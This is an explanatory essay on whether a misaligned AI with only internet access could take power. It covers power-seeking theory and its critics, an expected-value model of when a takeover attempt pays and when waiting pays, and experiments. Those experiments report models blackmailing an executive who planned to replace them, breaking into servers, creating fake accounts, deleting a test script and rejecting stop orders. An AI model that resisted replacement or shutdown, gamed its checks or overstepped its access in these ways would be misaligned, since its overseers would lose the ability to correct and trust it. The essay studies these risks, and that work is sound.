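# Would a capable AI with goals unlike ours gain power over people once deployed, even with only internet access?

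## The argument and the terms it uses

Much of the concern about advanced AI is about a scenario in which a company trains a system that reasons and plans at least as well as people do, but the system pursues something its makers did not intend. Once deployed, it gathers power until nobody can take that power back. A stronger version adds that the system could start with only an internet connection, without a robot body, weapons or an official post. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

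The argument for the scenario has six steps:

1. For most goals, power is useful, so an AI with almost any goal has a reason to seek it.
2. Deployment gives the AI ways to act.
3. Through these it can gain money, access and human help.
4. It can secure computing that its developer cannot switch off.
5. It can turn online influence into control of institutions and physical things.
6. People and other AIs fail to stop it in time.

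Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. An AI might have a use for power and still not pursue it. It might earn money but get caught renting servers, or keep copies of itself running for years without ever affecting anything offline. Even if every step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold would be only about 26 percent. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and an AI may be able to skip a step. If the developer never notices anything wrong, the AI doesn't need computing elsewhere, and an AI that already runs a power grid is most of the way to step 5.

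The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the standard version of the argument as six premises about the years to 2070: (1) people will be able to build powerful planning systems; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in high-impact ways; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that outcome will be an existential catastrophe. The conditional question starts later in the argument, because it takes misalignment as given, and roughly covers premises 4 and 5. Goals can go wrong in training because developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, or because a system learns a goal that fits the training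 tasks but differs from the intended one in other situations. As a small example, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests.

### Terms

Misaligned goals are goals an AI pursues that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Without the second condition, the term would also cover a harmless system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, as Thorstad points out. The takeover argument needs goals so far from the intended ones, or so weakly balanced by other goals, that the AI would accept people losing power in order to achieve them.

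An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. According to Carlsmith, a dangerous agent must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. It must also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model must be accurate enough to represent what the agent would achieve by gaining power over people. None of this requires consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the idea that only a conscious AI could be a threat as a common misconception.

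Power is the ability to get one's way on many matters even when others object. It can come from money, computing resources, information, followers, official position or force. Power is the usual example of an instrumental goal, which is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal, just as money helps people achieve most of their aims.

Deployment means putting a trained model to work, whether for the public or inside the company that built it (internal deployment). An AI's affordances are the actions open to it in a given deployment, such as reading web pages, sending messages, spending money or running code. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes affordances from permissions, which are what the AI is authorised to do with the tools it can reach. For example, an AI office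 assistant may have a working connection to the company's bank but no permission to make payments.

Four more terms concern where an AI runs. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. In autonomous replication, an AI sets up working copies of itself on other computers and keeps them running without human help. A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The last two can occur separately, since a rogue deployment could run inside the developer's own data centre and researchers could permit replication as part of a test.

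Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back. Takeover need not involve mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over civilisation's future.

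### Some power, decisive power, and trying

People discussing AI takeover often treat three claims as one: that an AI could gain some power, that it could gain decisive power, and that it would try to gain power. Evidence for one can leave the others unresolved.

AI agents have already gained some power, in the limited sense of obtaining access that nobody meant them to have. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. ABC News reported that some observers noted people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. The access was still unintended, but the break-ins provide very little evidence about whether an AI could keep control of a country if its inhabitants resisted.

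Power is decisive if everyone else acting together could not undo it. Large companies, criminal networks and very rich people have a great deal of power, but others still hold them in check. The gap between great power and decisive power is wide in Carlsmith's argument too. His threshold for high-impact power-seeking is more than a trillion dollars of damage, summed over all the systems involved, and he still needs a separate premise to get from there to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone.

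An AI's ability to gain power does not settle whether it would try. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists two requirements for the usual loss-of-control scenarios, that some AI systems be able to undermine human control and that some use that ability, by design or by accident. Thorstad distinguishes three claims about motive: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than the other two. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful to nearly everyone, though few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it.

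Motive also changes the kind of danger. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not *trying* to spread. A capable agent that was trying to spread would look for gaps in people's attempts to contain it, so a safeguard that works well against accidents may work badly against the agent.

Some of these claims have better evidence than others. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that would contribute to a loss of control. Some of these properties, such as persuasion and autonomous replication, are mostly about what an AI could do, while others, such as self-preservation and strategic deception, are more about what it would do. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence,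 not a probability. The main weakness was that the experiments took place in artificial settings. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict on ability is already out of date. Their point about method still applies. No responsible researcher could run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties, so the evidence may stay weak even if the capability exists.

### What internet access alone means

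An AI with only internet access starts with roughly what a person has at a keyboard. It can read pages, fill in forms and send messages, and in many deployments it can run code. It has no robot body, weapons, control of machinery or official position that lets it give people orders. The argument is that the AI could gain these through the internet, by paying people, persuading them or breaking into their systems. The argument therefore depends much more on steps 3 and 5 than it would for an AI that an army had already connected to its weapons.

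"Only internet access" can describe AIs with quite different abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists internet connectivity under "access" and puts opening accounts, executing code and making financial transactions under "permissions". Granting the access without the permissions is hard in practice, because a browser that can submit a form can often open an account. An AI can do much less with a tool that only fetches pages. Even a chatbot with no browser can affect the world through the people who read its answers. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to plan for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances and permissions. If that works, the tools an AI starts with are a poor guide to what it will have later.

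### Where the argument comes from

The worry is older than computers. The timeline of early ideas in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". The modern form begins with the mathematician Alan Turing. In a 1951 speech, he said that once machines had started to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) sets this speech beside Amodei's warning. Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) quotes another remark from that year, in which Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then the species should feel greatly humbled.

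The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason why the change might be fast. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Writers often quote the paper's remark that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but, as an essay on Gizmodo points out, they usually omit the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also leave out Good's opening sentence, which said that human survival depends on building the machine early.

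Good returned to the off switch in 1970, and the passage that lukeprog reproduces resembles an early version of steps 3 to 6. The machine needs only a reputation for good advice at the start. It could recommend who should operate it and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, later replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned.

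The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler argued that people could confine such a machine and still benefit from it, by surrounding it with rules or physical barriers and examining its results before using them. Vinge (1993) disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom. Vinge also argued that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour.

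Vinge's reply about the house assumes a good deal, since more time to think does not give the prisoner more information about the masters or oblige them to take its advice. Whether a clever prisoner could persuade a warned guard to release it depends as much on people as on intelligence. The AI-box experiments, in which one person plays the AI and another the guard, were an attempt to test this. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* later expanded the escape into a full takeover scenario. Companies have since moved away from Drexler's plan, because they sell agents whose value lies in acting on the open internet.

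### The dispute over "loss of control"

Regulators and researchers do not agree on what would count as losing control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes in full, describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues observe that this has arguably already happened, citing a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The people in charge regained control easily, so the event falls outside the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which requires "no clear path to regaining control". That wording left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery were possible but very expensive. The 2026 edition includes such cases, and *AI Loss of Control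 Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible".

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found no settled meaning for "loss of control", and proposed three degrees of it. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and their example is human extinction. They excluded human disempowerment from their study because they considered it too uncertain, so their scale has no obvious place for a takeover that people survive.

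A more basic dispute is about what people lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writers never define control. They define it as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, or "set and get goals" for short. They name four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. The parts of the system they rely on must also have goals that fit together well enough.

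AI can damage any of the four without gaining anything itself. For example, fake evidence made with AI is easy to produce and hard to check, and enough of it could leave judges unable to do their work. The court would then have lost control of its own task without any AI gaining control of the court. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a much larger version that doesn't require any AI to plan or seize anything. In it, AI systems come to provide most economic value and perform most functions of government, and states stop serving their citizens' interests.

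Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that it covers a skidding truck and the Titanic, and they accept that losses of control in this sense have existed for a long time. Such a broad term gives little help to a regulator who wants to know which AI incident is an emergency. Chin and colleagues answer that one must always say who has lost control and at what level. Some of the Titanic's passengers, for example, lost their luggage and their schedule but kept their lives.

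Even if an AI could never get past step 3 of the six-step argument, people might still lose control of their courts or governments by the slower route. An AI that reached step 4, with copies running on servers its developer could not find, would be out of its developer's control while farms, courts and parliaments went on working as before.

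## Why an AI with other goals would seek power, and when it would not

The first step of the argument is the claim that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to seek power. This is a case of what researchers call instrumental convergence, in which very different final goals lead to similar instrumental goals. If the claim is true, people can predict some of what a misaligned AI would do without knowing its goals.

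The computer scientist Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, stop others from changing their goals, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 and avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return without any urge to, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Bostrom listed five things that would help with almost any final goal: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent with a goal for next year is usually more likely to achieve it if it still exists then and still has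 that goal. Bostrom thought that keeping the same goal mattered more than survival for software that can copy itself, because losing one copy does little harm if the others carry on with the same work.

An AI with a modest goal might still seek more resources. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as it has no better use for those resources. Bostrom also wrote that an agent might not gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily or faces rivals of similar power. Both conditions apply to an AI that starts with a browser in a world full of companies, police forces and other AIs. The argument that an AI would seek power is therefore weakest at the start of the takeover scenario and grows stronger as the takeover progresses.

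### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the argument mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds where an agent's actions move it from state to state and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as any policy can. A number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is close to 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

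Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible reward functions, of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent cannot change it. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

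Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever and gets 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 on average, the expected value of the larger of two random draws. With nine states to choose from, the average rises to 9/10, so an agent with more options has more power, whatever it turns out to want.

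The proof that staying switched on is better for most goals works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can reach only by staying on gives a new reward function that makes staying on better. Each reward function that makes shutdown best can be paired with a different one that doesn't, so shutdown can't be best for a majority of them. If a very patient agent could settle either in shutdown or in any of nine other states, and all ten rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one in ten of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states.

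The video game Pac-Man has the same structure. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Under most reward functions, a patient player does best by not dying immediately, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the game's score.

The theorem leaves out much that matters for real AI systems. It covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they wrote that they did not yet understand when power-seeking policies would disempower anyone else. "Most reward functions" also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers try to choose good ones.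 A trained system may not even pursue the reward its developers chose, so we can't infer any particular system's goals from what is true of most reward functions.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad objects to predicting what an agent will do from the number of states open to it. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the theorem gives little reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

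The objection works well against the theorem as a forecast but less well against the informal argument, because an agent that wants a bridge built won't get one by being switched off or by doing something unrelated. Thorstad's other point is harder to answer. An agent acts on the values it has, so an AI that wants to shut down will do so no matter how many rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. Those rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced one of them, and the theorem doesn't cover training.

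In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the convergence claim by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between any two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow did find biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping the same desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. The bias towards keeping the same desires is in dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

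Gallow argues in part that pursuing power takes time and may fail. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow is unlikely to try for it for those reasons. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first.

However, the result about pairs of actions is less reassuring than it sounds. If 90 of 100 possible plans begin with getting money, and each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90 percent chance that the best plan begins with getting money. This is true even though, between any two plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow's bias towards later choices captures some of this effect. But having more choices isn't the same as having power over people, and Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity could close off options, because it leaves fewer agents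 to deal with.

Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of rewards, and Gallow draws desires at random. Real AI systems get their goals from training on human writing and human tasks, so neither method comes close to forecasting what they will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, so an AI's chance of success affects whether it would try to gain power.

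### When an attempt would be worth it

Most people who want money earn it. Trade usually leaves both sides better off, while theft risks prison, so even a selfish person can have good reasons to obey the law. Laws exist partly because people have different goals, and an AI with strange goals might have the same reasons to obey them. If it wanted to compute the digits of pi, it could do paid programming work and spend its earnings on computer time. This is a good objection to the claim that misaligned goals automatically lead to a takeover attempt, but it depends on the AI getting more through work and trade than it could by seizing resources.

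Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If it complies with what people want, it gets a share *c* of what it values. A takeover attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so an AI that maximises expected value will try when *p* is greater than *c*. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured *c* or *p* for a real AI.

With *c* = 0.2, the AI works reliably if its chance of success is 19 percent and tries to take over if its chance is 21 percent, so its behavior can change abruptly even though its goals are the same. Bostrom warned that an AI that had been cooperating would turn on people as soon as it expected to gain more that way.

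A risk-averse AI needs a higher chance of success before it will try to gain power. Suppose each extra unit of what the AI wants adds less value than the one before, so that a share *c* is worth √*c* to it. The AI then makes an attempt only if *p* is greater than √*c*.

| Share from complying (*c*) | Chance needed without risk aversion | Chance needed with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
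| 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.64 | 64% | 80% |

The size of the AI's goal matters a great deal, as the first row shows. An AI that wants as much of the world's computing power as possible for its own project might get a millionth of it by complying, and in that case almost any chance of takeover is worth taking. Even the risk-averse version needs only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. An AI that wants one modest thing that people are happy to provide has a *c* close to 1 and little reason to attempt a takeover.

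The AI may also lose less from a failed attempt than it does in the model. If failure still leaves it with a share *f*, it will try when *p* is greater than (*c* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). With *c* = 0.3, the AI needs a 30 percent chance of success if failure leaves it with nothing, but only 12.5 percent if failure leaves it with 0.2. If a developer responds to a caught attempt by restarting the same AI unchanged, the AI loses little by failing.

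*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes a way to raise *c*. They argue that AIs without rights and people who can switch them off at will face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI could then expect to profit from many small trades and would lose that income by attacking.

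The proposal should work best on an AI with modest or risk-averse goals. It does little about the AI in the first row of the table, which wants nearly all of the economy and would not be satisfied with any realistic share. Property rights would also let an AI build up money lawfully, and money raises *p*. The bargain is safe only while people can still punish an AI that breaks it.

### Waiting, replacement and warning signs

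An AI can wait before deciding whether to seek power. Suppose that *c* is negligible and that the AI has a 10 percent chance of success now, but would have a 40 percent chance in a year because people will have given it more access by then. If it is sure to still be running in a year, it does better to wait and will behave well in the meantime.

Now suppose the developer may replace the AI with a newer model that has different goals. If the chance of replacement within the year is *r*, waiting is worth (1 − *r*) × 0.4. That is 0.2 at *r* = 0.5 but only 0.04 at *r* = 0.9. The AI does better to wait if *r* is below 0.75, and to try now if it is above. The prospect of replacement can also lower *c*, since an AI that expects to be replaced has little to gain from continuing to comply.

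The result changes if the newer model might share the older one's goals, because the successor could then make the attempt. With a 90 percent chance of replacement and a 50 percent chance that the successor has the same goals, waiting is worth 0.22, so the AI should wait. Waiting is also worth less if defences improve faster than the AI's position, because *p* then falls over time.

Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about a capable AI's goals. A patient AI with misaligned goals may act like a trustworthy one for years, and may make no visible attempt to gain power until it has a good chance of success. A misaligned AI that overestimates its chances, or expects its developer to replace it soon, would be easier to notice because it would make attempts that mostly fail. Developers replace their models often, so if misaligned AIs exist, some clumsy failures should come before a competent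 attempt. A long period without any failures would be mildly reassuring. But a developer that trains away only the behaviour it catches could end up with models that make fewer attempts because they are more patient.

### Does training produce power-seeking?

In the model above, an AI is a calculating agent with a single goal. Amodei doubted that trained systems are like that in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. As he describes the usual argument, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them, so the model learns to seek power as a general habit and then treats the real world as one more task.

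Amodei thinks that people who believe a capable AI will inevitably seek power have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. The argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. According to Amodei, Anthropic's research suggests that models instead pick up many humanlike motivations, or personas, from their initial training text, and that later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out every step from the goal. Amodei concludes that misalignment is not inevitable, or even probable, "from first principles".

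Amodei still considers power-seeking a real risk, because models develop many strange behaviours that nobody intended, some of which will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model trained on a great deal of fiction about rebellious AIs might come to expect itself to rebel. A model might also conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else, or it might simply have a power-hungry personality. Offering such an AI a better deal would do little, because it wouldn't be weighing a takeover against the alternatives.

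The point about personas is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a description of today's models, but it may become less reassuring. Amodei notes that AI systems stay coherent for longer as they get more capable, because longer tasks require it. A company that wants an agent to work towards a target for weeks is asking for something closer to the single-minded planner in the older arguments.

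### What experiments on motive have found

The best-known experiments on motive are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs.

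In terms of the decision model, complying was worth almost nothing to the AI, and blackmail was the only promising option left because the researchers had deliberately removed gentler ones. The high blackmail rates therefore show what models may do when they have no good alternative, but are a poor guide to how often they would resort to blackmail in ordinary work.

Critics say experiments like this trap the model, because the story practically calls for blackmail. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will recognise only afterwards. In one Anthropic experiment that used real production training environments, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it where cheating was possible. After cheating, Claude took on other destructive behaviours, as if it had decided that it was a "bad person". Telling it that cheating was welcome in those environments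 solved the problem. The effect of this change in wording supports Amodei's view that a model's picture of itself affects its behaviour, and is hard to explain if the model was calculating how to gain power.

Role-play is another possible explanation for the blackmail, since a model trained on many thrillers may simply be continuing the story. The evidence is mixed. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. If the model were playing along with a story, we would expect more blackmail in the runs where it said it was in a test. Amodei also reports that a test model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. Neither result rules out role-play, because a model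 can treat "this is real" as part of the script, but both suggest that good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour outside one.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested for power-seeking in a more routine setting. They had seven models work as administrators of a sandboxed Linux computer. Each run was a single conversation containing ten tasks, with up to 25 turns per task. Every task could be completed harmlessly but also gave the model an opportunity to overreach. For example, a model setting up remote login could add its own key and keep permanent access. In some runs the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests, and in some they told it that they would check for shortcuts. Each model completed ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

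An AI judge flagged 51 of the tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of Gemini's rate came from cases where it started later tasks without instructions and made up the details, which Azarm and colleagues attributed to hallucination. The threat of termination did not raise the rate. The judge flagged 1 percent of tasks when the models received only the threat, compared with 2 percent when they received neither message. A strong drive for self-preservation should have raised the rate, although with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

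The low total leaves out refusals to stop when ordered, which look much more like resistance to control. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. In some runs, they sent the model a security alert with a valid code, ordering it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. The models wrote that the alerts were unverified or fraudulent, and Claude added that the message had arrived through the user's channel, where an impostor could have sent it. This caution is sensible against a hacker, but it would also lead a model to ignore a real emergency stop.

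Much of the other misbehaviour looks like persistence on a task. The judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 percent of those that took five or fewer. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server, then deleted the script that tested its work. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the termination threat by repairing earlier failures, and openly gave the 70 percent threshold as its reason. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and misbehaved least.

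SysAdmin is good evidence against a strong, general tendency to seek power in these seven models, which are older than the best systems of late 2026. It is weaker evidence about hidden power-seeking. The judge caught all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, but those were blatant cases, and people reviewed only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed as harmless. The researchers gave the models ordinary work and did not try to give them misaligned goals, so the low rate of power-seeking can't show how a model with such goals would behave.

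Over-persistence could still lead an AI to seek power if its job has no natural end, such as increasing a company's profits. An agent that won't give up on such a job would have a continuing use for money, access and protection from being switched off. An agent that oversteps only to finish a job has no use for the extra access once the job is done, and each SysAdmin task ended after at most 25 turns.

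## What an AI can do through the internet: accounts, money and break-ins

An AI with a motive to gain power still needs ways to act on it. These depend on how much internet access it has, which can range from a chat window to full use of a computer.

### From a chat window to a computer

At the lowest level of access, the AI only answers users in text and can act only through them. A model with millions of users could slant its advice on one subject for all of them, and users often run its code on their own machines. But it can't start a conversation, and in many products it remembers little of earlier ones. Users would have to carry out every step of a twenty-step plan, and the AI would often have no way to find out whether they had.

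An AI that can also read web pages can learn much more about its situation. It can find out who runs a company, what software a hospital uses, or when its own developer expects to release the next model, which matters if it is deciding whether to act now or wait. In theory, it still can't change anything or contact anyone.

Developers can be wrong about which level of internet access they have given an AI. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes agents that effectively had read-only access but still left roughly 18,000 posts on a largely dormant German programmers' wiki. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI systems, created more than 3,700 identities there and traded answers to their tasks. Researchers later found that OpenAI agents had used at least ten other websites to communicate without permission.

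Filling in forms is the first grade at which an AI openly acts on the world. It can write to strangers, apply for jobs, place orders, post reviews and sign up for services. This stands out less than it once did, because the share of web traffic that comes from bots grew rapidly in 2025, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026). An AI can also pretend to be several people, as a Claude model did in a July 2026 test when it made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. But at this grade an AI has no money, and its new accounts have no contacts or track record. Banks, employers and government offices also usually ask for documents that it doesn't have.

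Lasting accounts and money fill much of that gap. An AI that keeps the same email address for a year can build contacts and a reputation, and store notes for a plan that takes months. With money it can buy services, computing and people's time. At this grade, it has most of what a remote worker has. Amodei describes a powerful AI as having every interface that a person working virtually would have, so that it could order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions.

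A remote worker also has legal rights that the AI lacks. The AI can't own property or enforce a contract, so any bank account it uses is in the name of a person or company that can close it. Cryptocurrency is harder for a bank or court to freeze, but an AI can't go to the police if a thief takes its coins. An AI with misaligned goals would therefore hold its money less securely than a criminal does, at least until a person or company acted as the money's legal owner.

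An AI with only a browser is limited to what websites offer, one page at a time, but one that can run code can make its own tools, repeat an action thousands of times, start other agents and look for flaws in other computers. It still doesn't control the machine it runs on. Whoever does can inspect its work or stop it, and a sandbox adds a further barrier.

An AI doesn't have to reach these grades in order. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no direct internet access, but they could run code and used that ability to get online.

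### An AI without a body

A common objection is that an AI without a body is harmless because it can't pick up a weapon or stop a person from unplugging it. On this view, the worst it can do is produce unwelcome text.

An AI doesn't need a body to cause damage. In 2024 a faulty software update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and disrupted hospitals around the world (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). The cause was a mistake in a file, and the computers failed without anyone touching them. Exercising ordinary power doesn't require a body either. A chief executive who works from home may never see the company's warehouses, but can have goods moved between them by sending messages.

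The objection is stronger as a claim about keeping power. The 2024 outage did enormous damage but gave nobody control of an airline or a hospital. It ended because people repaired the machines, many of which technicians had to restart by hand. An AI with no body would depend on the same kind of people. Its servers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so if it wrecked the economy that supplies them, it would soon stop running. Employees follow the executive's messages because they expect wages and accept the executive's authority, and an AI would need a substitute for both. Until it had one, people could refuse its instructions and physically disconnect the machines it relied on.

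An AI that wanted only to cause harm could ignore most of this, but one that wanted power would have to keep many people working, at least until machines could replace them.

### Earning money

The least conspicuous way for an AI to get resources is to earn them by working. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on past paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

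An agent that fails most of its projects can still make a profit. Suppose a client pays $200 for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, and each attempt costs $20 in computing. These prices are invented. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the agent takes in an average of $5 per attempt, so it loses $15. At 41.3 percent, it takes in about $83 and makes a profit of about $63. The agent breaks even at 10 percent, and above that rate it can cover its running costs and use the surplus to run more copies of itself.

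Actual earnings would probably be lower than this suggests. Agents in the index receive their projects, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, agree a price and get paid. A freelancer who failed six jobs in ten would also soon have terrible reviews, unless they could tell which work was bad and hold it back. And an AI working for itself would compete with AIs that do the same work for their owners. If all of them can do a job cheaply, the price of that job will fall towards the cost of the computing.

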